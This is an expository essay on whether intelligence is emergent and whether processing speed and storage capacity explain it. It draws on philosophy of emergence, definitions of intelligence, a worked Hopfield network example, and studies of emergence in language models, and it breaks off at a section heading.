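# Is Intelligence Emergent, and Do Processing Speed and Storage Capacity Explain It?

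## What do "intelligence", "emergent", "speed" and "storage" mean here?

Intelligence, in the general sense, is the capacity to learn and to solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists measure it in people, biologists compare it between species, and computer scientists try to build it. Two claims about its origin recur in all three fields. The emergence claim is that intelligence arises from the interaction of many parts that are not themselves intelligent, such as nerve cells. The capacity claim is that a system's intelligence depends only on how fast it computes and how much it can store. People often hold both claims, since brains and large computers have many parts as well as a lot of capacity. But the key words in each claim have several meanings, and part of the disagreement is over what those words mean.

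### Emergence, weak and strong

An emergent property belongs to a whole but to none of its parts alone, and it arises from how the parts interact. Graphite and diamond are both made of carbon atoms, but graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent. A single carbon atom has none of these properties. Equal weights of graphite and diamond contain equal numbers of atoms, so the difference comes from how the atoms are arranged. In *Emergence*, a review of the idea across the sciences, the physicist McKenzie (2025) treats such new properties of the whole as the defining feature of emergence. He leaves open whether other features associated with it, such as unpredictability, are necessary or sufficient.

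If novelty alone made something emergent, filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify, as the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). Philosophers therefore distinguish two stricter notions of emergence.

A system's behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but is hard to foresee without simulating or observing them. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines this more exactly for a system whose parts each have a state, with a rule that fixes how those states change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of such a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the outside conditions (in the simplest case, just the starting state), but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step after step.

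His main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, expands wildly and throws off smaller moving patterns. The rule and the starting pattern determine whether it will grow for ever, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it. After 1,103 steps, it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

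For Bedau, even an ideal calculator would have to go through the steps, so the need to simulate does not come from human ignorance. Chalmers uses a looser test, counting a high-level fact as weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level principles, which makes emergence depend partly on the observer. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, keeps Bedau's condition and also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that some description shorter than a full listing captures them. This excludes outcomes that only simulation reveals but that have no pattern.

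Strong emergence means that a whole has properties or powers that nobody could derive, even in principle, from complete knowledge of its parts. If such properties exist, physics needs additional fundamental laws to connect them to the parts. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not work out what it is like to see red. Bedau grants that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". He also observes that when its defenders were asked for scientific uses of the idea, they kept citing the same papers by two authors, and most of those papers were about twenty-five years old.

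The claim that intelligence is emergent is best read as a claim about weak emergence. It does not need strong emergence, because intelligence, on any of the definitions below, concerns what a system does or learns to do, and Chalmers holds that someone with all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else. Whether calling intelligence "emergent" in this sense explains anything is a separate dispute.

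### Three definitions of intelligence

Psychologists start from the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as spatial puzzles. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the statistical factor that captures these correlations g, for "general intelligence". Some researchers equate intelligence with g. It is calculated by comparing many people, so it describes how members of a group differ, and a machine on its own has no g. Researchers can't tell from g alone what produces the correlations, and they have rival theories about it.

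In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) compares intelligence to physical fitness. If people were tested on sprinting, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, their scores would correlate, and a "physical g" would appear. This would not mean that a fit person can handle any physical task (human bodies are not suited to the surface of Venus), or that fitness reduces to one ingredient such as muscle mass.

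The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would fit machines and animals as well as people. They collected definitions from psychologists and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

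Here π is the agent, which chooses the actions, and μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Υ is the weighted total of these expected rewards. Each additional bit in K(μ) halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes three more bits to describe counts for an eighth as much.

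The sum runs over every computable environment, so it favours breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one rather complex environment and fails in nearly all the rest. A crude program that records which actions worked in which situations would score higher. Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no procedure finds K in every case. The weighting rests on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that principle as a justification for the definition.

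Chollet instead objects to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can make a system skilled at a known task by building in the relevant knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, so that skill doesn't show that the system could cope with anything new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

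He also defines "difficulty of generalizing" in terms of shortest programs. He starts with the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice situations and measures how much more programming it would take to turn it into one that performs well enough on the test. He then divides that amount by the length of the shortest program that performs well enough on the test. The result is zero if the practice solution already works on the test, and close to one if practice gave almost no help.

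On this view, intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and Chollet considers it unsound to aim for the universal intelligence that Legg and Hutter describe. He offers his definition as useful, and as one of many valid ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether everything covered by that broad notion reduces to it.

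### How the choice of definition tilts the answer

Suppose three programs play a card game equally well. The memorizer was built with a stored answer for every position. The learner picked up the game in fifty practice rounds. The searcher is given only the rules and tries billions of continuations before each move.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the three score the same on this game because the formula depends only on results. Legg and Hutter write that they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of answers. They also reject definitions that build in limited resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human because its brain is smaller. They consider efficiency a worthy goal of AI research, but not part of what intelligence means.

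Under Chollet's definition, the memorizer scores close to zero and the learner scores well. The definition penalizes a system for relying on priors and experience but not for using computation, so a very fast searcher with few priors and little experience avoids the penalty. A measure of success rewards every kind of brute force, whereas Chollet's efficiency measure penalizes stored answers and endless practice but not raw speed by itself.

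How easy the capacity claim is to defend depends on the definition of intelligence. Enough storage could in principle produce intelligence if only success counts, but if intelligence means efficient learning, storage cannot produce it, though speed still might. With g, the question becomes whether people who score higher have faster minds or more storage capacity. Neither definition for machines is a safe default. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, finds that performance definitions risk being so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while skill-acquisition definitions risk measuring aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle.

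### Speed, storage and the algorithm

Processing speed is how many elementary operations a system performs per unit of time, and storage capacity is how much information it can hold. The units depend on the system.

| System | Speed | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Digital computer | Operations per second, often floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic | Bits, or bytes of eight bits |
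| Brain | No agreed unit; one common approach counts signals per second across synapses, the junctions between nerve cells | No agreed unit; one common approach multiplies the number of synapses by an assumed number of bits for each |
| Person taking a test | Time needed for simple mental tasks | Working memory capacity: how much the person can hold and manipulate at one time |
| Artificial neural network | Operations per second of the machine that runs it | Parameters: the adjustable numbers in which training stores what the network has learned |

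The entries for the brain are the least certain. Counting chemical events inside each nerve cell as operations gives a far higher speed than counting only the signals between cells. Psychological measures such as reaction time reflect the working of the whole brain rather than the number of elementary operations it performs.

For neural networks the conversion is simple arithmetic. A network with 10 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 20 gigabytes. In the simplest design, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per fragment of text, or about 20 billion operations per fragment. Total computation is speed multiplied by time, so a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second does 10^21 of them in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. AI researchers usually work with such totals, so a slower machine that runs for longer can substitute for a faster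 one.

None of these quantities describes the algorithm, which is the procedure that the hardware runs. For example, a computer looking up a name in an alphabetical list of a million may need a million comparisons if it reads from the top. It needs at most 20 if it opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. In the worst case, the halving method finishes fifty times sooner even on a machine a thousand times slower.

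People show a similar split. They can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads because they lack the working memory, which is a shortage of capacity. But Chollet also cites experiments in which people were good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, apparently because they could use perceptual strategies that evolved for navigation. When experimenters asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. The speed and storage of their brains had not changed between the two tasks, which suggests that they lacked a suitable method.

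In a neural network, storage and algorithm are easy to confuse. The number of parameters is a measure of capacity, but their values largely determine the procedure the trained network carries out. Before training, when the values are random, the network has the same capacity but can do almost nothing useful.

### Necessary, sufficient, explanatory

"Intelligence depends on speed and storage" could mean three things. Speed and storage could be necessary, so that intelligence cannot occur without them. They could be sufficient, so that having them guarantees intelligence. Or they could explain why intelligence is greater in one case than in another.

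Fuel is necessary to run an engine, but it is not sufficient, because the engine needs other parts too. If two cars both have full tanks, fuel does not explain why one engine outperforms the other, but if one tank is empty, it does. Whether a factor explains a difference depends on which cases are compared, because a factor that hardly varies within a group cannot account for the variation in that group. Speed and storage might therefore explain little about why one person reasons better than another and a good deal about why this year's AI model outperforms an older one.

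Few people dispute that intelligence requires some speed and some storage, since a system must perform operations and retain information to learn. The serious questions are how much of each a given task requires, whether enough of both would be sufficient for intelligence, and how far they explain observed differences in intelligence.

### The two claims at their strongest

The strongest form of the emergence claim is that no part of an intelligent system is intelligent, that the intelligence of the whole still follows from the parts and their interactions, and that nobody could predict that intelligence without simulating or observing the system.

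Speed and storage are not enough for intelligence by themselves, as the untrained network shows, so the capacity claim has to be qualified. The qualified claim is that speed and storage are necessary for intelligence, and that enough of both is sufficient if a system also has a general method of learning and something to learn from. The claim also includes the idea that when two such systems differ in intelligence, a difference in speed or storage explains it.

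A person can accept both claims if they think that a mind is a mass of simple units and that more and faster units always make a better one. Someone else may accept emergence but reject capacity, because two networks with the same number of units and the same speed can differ in their wiring, much as diamond and graphite differ in the arrangement of their atoms. A third person may accept capacity but reject emergence, holding that intelligence adds up as weight does, with each part contributing a little of its own and nothing new in the whole. Finally, a person may reject both if they credit intelligence to a soul, or to some inner reasoner that is already intelligent, and think its quality has nothing to do with speed or size.

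Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't necessarily support the other. If larger networks solved more problems, that would support the capacity claim, but it would not show that their skill was hard to predict from their parts. Showing that simple units can produce problem-solving no one predicted would support the emergence claim, but adding more units still might not help.

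## Does intelligence emerge from simpler parts, and does saying so explain it?

Nobody yet understands a generally intelligent system well enough to trace its intelligence back to its parts, but one mental function, recalling something from a fragment, can be traced this way. A person who hears a few bars of a song can often remember the rest, whereas a computer usually finds a stored item by its address. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether many simple model neurons could recall whole items from fragments without anyone designing a circuit for the job. In his example, the system should retrieve a full physics reference from "& Wannier, (1941)" and ideally even from the misspelling "Vannier".

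### A memory that no unit holds

Hopfield's network is a set of units that are each either on or off. Each pair of units has a connection with a certain strength, called its weight. Hopfield wrote the two states as 1 and 0, but the sums are easier by hand with +1 and −1, which Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025) use in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*. Three formulas define the network:

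Weights: wᵢⱼ = Σ pᵢpⱼ, summed over all stored patterns p (no unit connects to itself)

Update: xᵢ becomes +1 if Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ is positive and −1 if it is negative, summed over all other units j

Energy: E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, summed over every i and j

Here xᵢ is the current state of unit i, and pᵢ is its state in a stored pattern. For each stored pattern, the first formula adds 1 to the weight between two units if their states match and subtracts 1 if they differ. To recall a pattern, a user sets the units to a starting state and lets them update one at a time, in random order. Each unit multiplies the state of every other unit by the weight between them, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total.

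Suppose the network has eight units and stores two patterns, A and B. The user starts it in pattern A with unit 1 wrong.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Starting state | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weight to unit 1 | none | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
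| Weight × starting state | none | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Units 1 and 3 match in both patterns, so the weight between them is +2. Units 1 and 2 match in A but differ in B, so the two contributions to their weight cancel. The bottom row adds up to +6, which is positive, so unit 1 switches to +1 and the network has recovered A. For each of the other seven units, the same sum gives the sign the unit already has, so only unit 1 changes, whichever unit is updated first.

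The energy formula, which has the same form as one physicists use for magnets, explains why the network settles. When a unit changes, the energy changes by minus the product of that change and the unit's total. The update rule only moves a unit towards the sign of its total, so the product is positive and the energy falls. In the example, unit 1 rises by 2 and its total is 6, so the energy drops by 12, from −12 to −24. Eight units have only 256 possible states, so the energy cannot keep falling and the network must eventually stop changing. The weight rule puts the stored patterns at low points, where changing any single unit would not reduce the energy.

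Hopfield tested how well the network could recover a stored pattern from an altered version. With 30 units and five random patterns, it reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time if the starting state differed from that pattern in five units or fewer. When twelve units differed, the success rate was about 20%, twice what chance would give. When the starting state was random, about one run in ten ended in a stable state with no obvious meaning. Yampolskaya and Mehta explain that the most common of these false memories are mixtures of stored patterns.

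A network can also store only a limited number of patterns. In a network of 100 units, Hopfield found that five random patterns were almost always perfectly recallable, but with fifteen, about half drifted to something quite different. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, later calculated a limit of about 0.14 for very large networks, so 1,000 units can hold roughly 140 random patterns. (The example above stores 0.25 patterns per unit, but A and B barely interfere with each other because they match in exactly half their units.) Adding patterns beyond the limit makes all patterns, old and new, irretrievable unless the network has some way of forgetting.

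The limit depends on the update rule as well as the number of units. Yampolskaya and Mehta describe newer versions that use a different rule and have a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of units. But the new rule uses the patterns themselves, so they still have to be stored somewhere.

No single unit in the network holds pattern A, nor does any single weight, because every weight mixes contributions from both patterns. Yet the recall follows entirely from the three formulas, so it isn't strongly emergent. Chalmers lists networks of this general kind as examples of weak emergence because their behaviour can be deduced, though perhaps with great difficulty. Bedau's stricter test, that the outcome can be found only by simulation, gives a mixed result. Amit and his colleagues calculated the capacity without running a network, but finding where a large network will end up from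 an arbitrary starting state generally requires running it.

Hopfield's network models memory, which is only part of intelligence. He claimed only "some capacity for generalization" for it. When he altered the weights to make it step through a sequence of patterns, he could not get sequences longer than four, and the network did not follow even those faithfully. The network shows that a recognizable mental function can arise from units that lack it, which makes it easier to believe that other mental functions arise this way too, but it doesn't show how reasoning or learning would do so.

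### Is any part of the mind strongly emergent?

The philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic defence of strong emergence in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), where he compared a clock with silver chloride. Someone who had never seen a clock could predict its behaviour from a description of how it is built and general rules about springs and rigid bodies. But as far as Broad knew, nobody could predict the properties of silver chloride from those of silver, chlorine and all their other compounds, so chemists had to study silver chloride itself.

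Broad accepted that the parts determine the whole, since silver and chlorine combined in the right way always have the properties of silver chloride. But there seemed to be no general law from which those properties followed. He used "emergent" to mean what philosophers now call "strongly emergent."

Broad's chemical example no longer holds, because quantum mechanics later explained chemical bonds in terms of electrons and nuclei. Broad had claimed only that chemistry looked emergent as far as anyone knew. He was much surer that sensory qualities such as colour and heat were emergent. He argued that a law connecting an arrangement of particles with the appearance of red could not be reduced to laws about how particles move, and that each irreducible kind of sensory quality would need at least one law of its own.

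Chalmers holds a similar view of consciousness. Besides the colour-blind scientist, he imagines a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. He thinks such a world is logically coherent, and if it is, the physical facts alone do not entail that anyone is conscious. He still thinks that brain states fix conscious states in the actual world. He distinguishes emergent qualities, such as the look of red, from emergent behaviour, in which some high-level arrangement makes particles move in ways that the ordinary low-level laws do not cover. Consciousness is the only case of emergent qualities he accepts. He doesn't know whether emergent behaviour exists, but if it does, he expects to find it in quantum mechanics.

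The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that strong emergence has trouble explaining how an emergent property could cause anything. *Emergence: Core Ideas and Issues* (Kim, 2006) concludes that the doctrine requires "downward" causation, from the emergent property to the physical parts, but may be untenable because of it. Suppose that pain makes someone pull a hand away from a flame. According to the emergentist, a brain state determines the pain. But if the laws of physics are complete, that brain state is already enough to cause the movement, so the pain contributes nothing. The only alternative is that every such movement has two separate causes, each sufficient by itself, which is hard to believe. *Emerging from the Causal Drain* (Corry, 2013) concludes that if the argument succeeds, a high-level property must either be identical with a lower-level physical property or have no effects.

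According to Corry, the most prominent objection is that the argument doesn't apply to some notions of causation. For example, the pain caused the movement in one sense if the hand would have stayed put without the pain, and that can be true even if a brain state was also sufficient. *Emergence, supervenience, and realization* (2002) argues instead that emergent properties can have causal powers that the properties beneath them lack, so each cause would contribute something different. However, if those powers affect how particles move, the ordinary laws of physics are incomplete inside brains, and Chalmers knows of no compelling evidence for that.

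This dispute largely doesn't apply to problem-solving. Kim holds that if a property can be defined by what it does, we can reduce it by finding the mechanism that does it, so it isn't emergent in Broad's sense. If "pain" just meant a state that tissue damage typically causes and that makes an animal avoid the source, neuroscientists could reduce pain by finding the brain state with that role. Many philosophers doubt that such a definition captures how pain feels. But "recall" does just mean recovering a whole memory from part of it, and the weights and update rule in Hopfield's network do that.

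Intelligence, as defined earlier, is likewise what a system does or learns to do, so a mechanism that accounts for this would fully explain intelligence. *Phenomenal emergence*, a philosophical survey, similarly distinguishes the type of emergence that fits consciousness from the type that fits some properties of robots and neural networks. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings are intelligent could still call intelligence strongly emergent, but their argument would be about consciousness.

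### Does the word "emergent" explain anything?

If intelligence is weakly emergent, some mechanism produces it, and the next question is what that mechanism is. W. Daniel Hillis, who designed a computer with tens of thousands of processors working in parallel, thought that talk of emergence often served to avoid this question. *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988) starts from the hope that a large enough network of artificial neurons would begin to think. Hillis called the idea "seductive" because it seems to offer a way to build intelligence without understanding it. But it doesn't explain how to construct such a network or why it would work. He suspected that the idea also appeals to people who fear mechanical explanations of the mind, because it lets them believe that thought has physical causes while holding that nobody can explain it in terms of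 those causes.

Hillis didn't conclude that builders need a complete theory. He gave two examples in which a little understanding went a long way.

The first was the simulation of fluids. Engineers need to know how whirlpools form behind a barrier, but they can solve the equations of flow only in a few simple cases. Physicists had found that they could simulate huge numbers of identical particles, all moving at the same speed along a hexagonal grid and colliding like billiard balls. Real molecules don't behave like this, but the simulated collisions conserve energy and the number of particles, which was enough to produce whirlpools and turbulence that looked just like those in real fluids. Hillis stressed that the people who built the model already knew a lot about fluids, and so could tell which features of the molecules they had to keep.

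In the second example, Hillis used simulated evolution to produce programs that sort numbers. Each program was a pattern of comparisons and exchanges. Programs that sorted accurately and efficiently were more likely to survive, and the survivors produced offspring that combined their parents' instructions, with occasional random mutations. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands of programs had produced very efficient sorters. Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked, and he admitted that if the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

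In both cases, somebody had to know something specific, such as which quantities to conserve or what to reward, and emergence happened after they had used that knowledge. The sorting programs also show that people can build a system without understanding it, so building an intelligent machine would not prove that anyone had explained intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, was harsher in a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*. He objected that nearly everything larger than a fundamental particle arises from the interaction of smaller things, so calling intelligence emergent rules nothing out. He also argued that learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't help anyone predict behaviour they couldn't predict before. As a test, he proposed deleting the word. A reader learns no more from "intelligence is an emergent product of neurons" than from "intelligence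 is a product of neurons". He didn't mind people saying that one thing emerges from another as long as they then gave a specific model, which others could judge on its merits.

I would be easy to leave the matter there, but the word can do some work even before anyone has a model.

 

If a capacity emerges from many simple parts, no single special part supplies it. Broad contrasted this view of life with that of some biologists of his day, who explained life by an "entelechy", a component that living bodies contain and dead ones lack. In an emergent theory, the same components behave differently when arranged differently. If intelligence is emergent in this sense, the brain has no inner reasoner or central controller that directs everything else. Hopfield's network has no such controller. No unit keeps an index of the stored patterns, and the units do not share a clock.

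The word can also refer to a class of explanations. In notes he wrote as a graduate student, Chalmers suggested reserving "emergence" for complex and interesting behaviour that results from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. This definition includes the patterns in the Game of Life but excludes the results of a COBOL business program, which depend on the complicated way a programmer has organized simple circuits. Chalmers noted that many biological systems would fail the test too. Whether human intelligence is emergent in this sense is an open factual question, because the brain's abilities might come from an intricate layout that evolution built up piece by piece.

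A claim of this kind can lead to experiments. If a function is collective, the details of the parts should not matter much, and Hopfield tested this. He replaced every weight with just its sign and found that a network of 100 units made about as many errors with nine patterns as the original did with twelve. When he made every connection one-way, errors became more common, but the network still settled into stable states, whereas most computer programs would fail after comparable changes.

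Such robustness is weak evidence of emergence by itself, because engineers can design it in. Hillis pointed out that the error-correcting memory in ordinary computers can lose a whole chip without losing any data, because engineers have spread the data across all the chips.

Yudkowsky's complaint therefore applies to the bare statement that intelligence is emergent, but not to every use of the word. Calling intelligence emergent can rule out an inner reasoner and suggest where to look for an explanation, but the explanation itself has to come from a model. *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* credits Hopfield's model with isolating precisely the mechanism behind associative memory, even though the model doesn't represent real nerve cells in detail. In their 2025 book *The Emergent Mind*, the psychologists Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland take the same approach on a larger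 scale, using networks of simple units to explain how minds arise in people and machines.

### A stricter test: does the system use its own summary?

For "emergent" to mean more than "made of interacting parts", it needs a test that some systems fail. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes a demanding one in its discussion of large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Researchers have called these models' abilities emergent when benchmark scores jumped unexpectedly, or when a model could do something nobody had trained it to do. Krakauer and colleagues think neither is enough to show emergence.

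Their minimum requirement is coarse-graining, which means replacing many small-scale details with a few large-scale variables that still predict what the system does. Engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. In Hopfield's network, one such variable is the overlap with a stored pattern, which is the average, over all units, of the unit's state multiplied by its state in the pattern. An overlap of 1 means a perfect match, and an overlap of 0 means that half the units match. In the example above, the starting state has an overlap of 0.75 with A and −0.25 with B. Yampolskaya and Mehta rewrite the update rule in terms of overlaps, so five overlaps can replace the 1,000 unit states in a network of that size that stores five patterns.

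Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organization with a simpler description | Enough molecules together behave as a fluid |
| Criticality | A rapid or abrupt change produces a new organization with its own description | A material becomes magnetic as its temperature changes |
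| Compression | The system forms shorter internal descriptions and uses them to work better or more cheaply | Perception that works from a few summary features of a scene |
| Novel bases | The system discovers a small internal "alphabet" from which it can build up many cases | A few visual features that combine to represent many images |
| Generalization | What the system acquires in one task helps it with different tasks | Brain maps of physical space that also serve non-spatial information |

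The first two conditions concern how a new organization comes about, while compression and novel bases concern what the system contains. An abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. For example, a program can improve suddenly when a programmer adds the last line it needs to work, but nothing has emerged.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two sources of complexity. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, without being designed or trained to. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in a great deal of structure from a complex environment, as brains do in learning and language models do in training. Training adjusts every parameter individually, so an impressive result may simply reflect what the model was trained on.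 For that reason, they argue that behaviour alone can never establish emergence in a language model, and that researchers have to find the large-scale variables inside it.

Hopfield's network, one of their knowledge-in examples, combines the two sources. The stored patterns come from outside, through the weight rule, but the ability to complete and correct them comes from the interactions. Hillis expected something similar of intelligent machines. In a story he presented as a parable rather than a theory, apes imitated one another's songs, some songs came to carry useful information, and human intelligence grew out of the partnership between the apes' brains and the songs. He guessed that an emergent machine would be like the ape, and that people would have to fill it with human knowledge before it could think. If he was right, the number and speed of the parts can explain only part of the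 result.

### The Othello network

A network that plays the board game Othello is a useful test case because researchers knew exactly what it had learned from. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The legal moves depend on the whole position. The researchers trained the network only on sequences of legal moves, written as symbols, and never gave it a board or the rules. When they examined its internal activity, they found a representation of the current position.

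This is the kind of thing Krakauer and colleagues are looking for. A position summarizes everything in the preceding moves that affects which moves are legal next, so a network that tracked the position would be using a coarse-grained description of its own data. The network was not made larger, so this case is quite different from a jump in benchmark scores.

They still decline to count it as certain. One later study claimed that the internal model was a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules of thumb, in which case it may not compress the game much. A network can also contain information that it does not use. Researchers can test for this by altering the internal board and checking whether the predicted moves change to match. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built the network, reported in 2023 that they could steer its predictions this way, but Krakauer and colleagues think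 the evidence that the representation was responsible for the network's success is weak. More experiments of this kind could resolve the disagreement, which is about how much evidence is enough, but no experiment could settle the bare claim that the network's skill is emergent.

### Is intelligence doing more with less?

Even if a network passed this test for Othello, Krakauer and colleagues would say it has only an emergent capability. They reserve "emergent intelligence" for a system that uses coarse-grained descriptions internally to solve a broad range of problems, and can adapt them from one problem to another with small changes. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists carried over by analogy from gravity to electricity and sound. A pocket calculator contains several very efficient methods, but it can't modify one to make another, so it is capable without being intelligent.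 A gifted mathematician may calculate poorly and yet explain a great deal with a few ideas. They propose "less is more" as the slogan for intelligence, in contrast to "more is different", the slogan for emergence in physics.

They support this with an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. The correct answers depended on which set was in force. By trial and error, both species developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that let them infer which set applied. But in people, a brief verbal explanation reorganized a large population of nerve cells into the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated this kind of change in a language model, and they called emergent intelligence in such models unproven. Higher scores since then would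 not be enough to meet their criterion, which concerns what happens inside the model.

One objection is that they build efficiency into their definition of intelligence, which they describe as solving problems "quickly and parsimoniously", with as little energy as possible. A system that succeeds by using vast amounts of computation then cannot count as very intelligent, whatever it achieves, and the capacity claim is false by definition. Neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor Chollet's penalizes a system for using energy or computation.

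Part of their position still holds if we treat efficiency as evidence of intelligence instead of its definition. Suppose one program adds three-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table. The table needs a million entries, one for each pair of numbers from 000 to 999, and it is no help with four digits. Another program stores the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it can add numbers of any length. The second program is smaller because it captures the structure of addition, which also lets it handle new cases. A system that solves many unfamiliar problems with little storage has probably found similar regularities, since it has no room for a table. This is a good reason to look for compression inside AI models. It also explains why two systems with equal capacity can differ greatly in what they can do.

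The argument doesn't work for energy. The same adding program uses more electricity on an old chip than on a new one, but it is no less intelligent on the old chip. Energy use depends partly on the hardware, while compression is a property of the algorithm, and "less is more" doesn't distinguish between them.

Human reasoning is also economical only at the level of ideas and symbols. A short explanation can reorganize what a person knows because that person already has years of experience with language and a brain with roughly 10^15 synapses, according to an estimate Hillis cites. The monkeys could not use the explanation. Humans may therefore need a great deal of storage and processing to do more with less.

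## Could enough memory or speed amount to intelligence by itself?

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that could run any program written on its tape. General-purpose computers share this property, called universality. Any such computer can run any other's programs if it has enough time and memory.

Suppose a program written for computer A needs to run on computer B, whose circuits use different basic instructions. An emulator on B can read the program's instructions one at a time and make the changes that A's circuits would have made. If B needs 50 steps to imitate each of A's, the program takes 50 times as many steps but gives the same answers. B also needs enough memory for the emulator and everything A would have held.

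Hardware limits how large a program can be and how fast it runs, but the program determines what the machine does. For example, a payroll program finishes sooner on a faster computer, but that computer still can't play chess without a chess program.

In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) uses the example of *Flatland*, an 1884 novel about intelligent beings who live in two dimensions. A critic objected that intelligence needs a densely connected brain, and that on a flat surface even five things cannot all be wired to one another without two wires crossing. Dennett replied that signals could take turns at a crossing, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could then have any connections a solid one has, but it would be slower.

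Universality concerns only computing. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes fun of the complaint that Turing's machine can't toast bread. The machine would need a toaster attached to do that, but it could then handle the toaster's logic. Universality also doesn't limit how long a computation takes, so an emulated program might finish in a second or in a billion years.

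### Is the missing ingredient an idea?

In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch used universality to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as generally as people do, must be possible. He reasoned that a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate any physical object in as much detail as anyone likes, and the brain is a physical object, so some program would do what the brain does. Yet he thought there had been no progress towards AGI in sixty years. He concluded that the field lacked an idea rather than faster computers, because nobody understood how people create new explanations and so nobody could write a program to do it.

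*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, objects that Deutsch's 1980s proof of universality concerned quantum computation, a broader notion than Turing's. But an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, although the known general methods become exponentially slower as the quantum computer grows. If brains depended on quantum computation, which few neuroscientists believe, an ordinary computer could still run the right program in principle, but perhaps too slowly to be useful.

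The argument that universality implies a missing idea is weaker. Universality shows that a suitable program exists, but not how much speed or storage it would need, so a shortage of hardware could also have held the field back. An intelligent program could also exist before anyone understood it, because a learning method might find one, much as simulated evolution found Hillis's sorting programs.

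Deutsch was also writing before large language models, and many researchers would now reject his claim that there had been no progress. Their examples might not persuade him, since he said in a later Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

His argument shows that, on any given machine, the program determines whether behaviour is intelligent. But the right program might be trivial, with memory or speed accounting for nearly all of the intelligence.

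### A machine that looks up every reply

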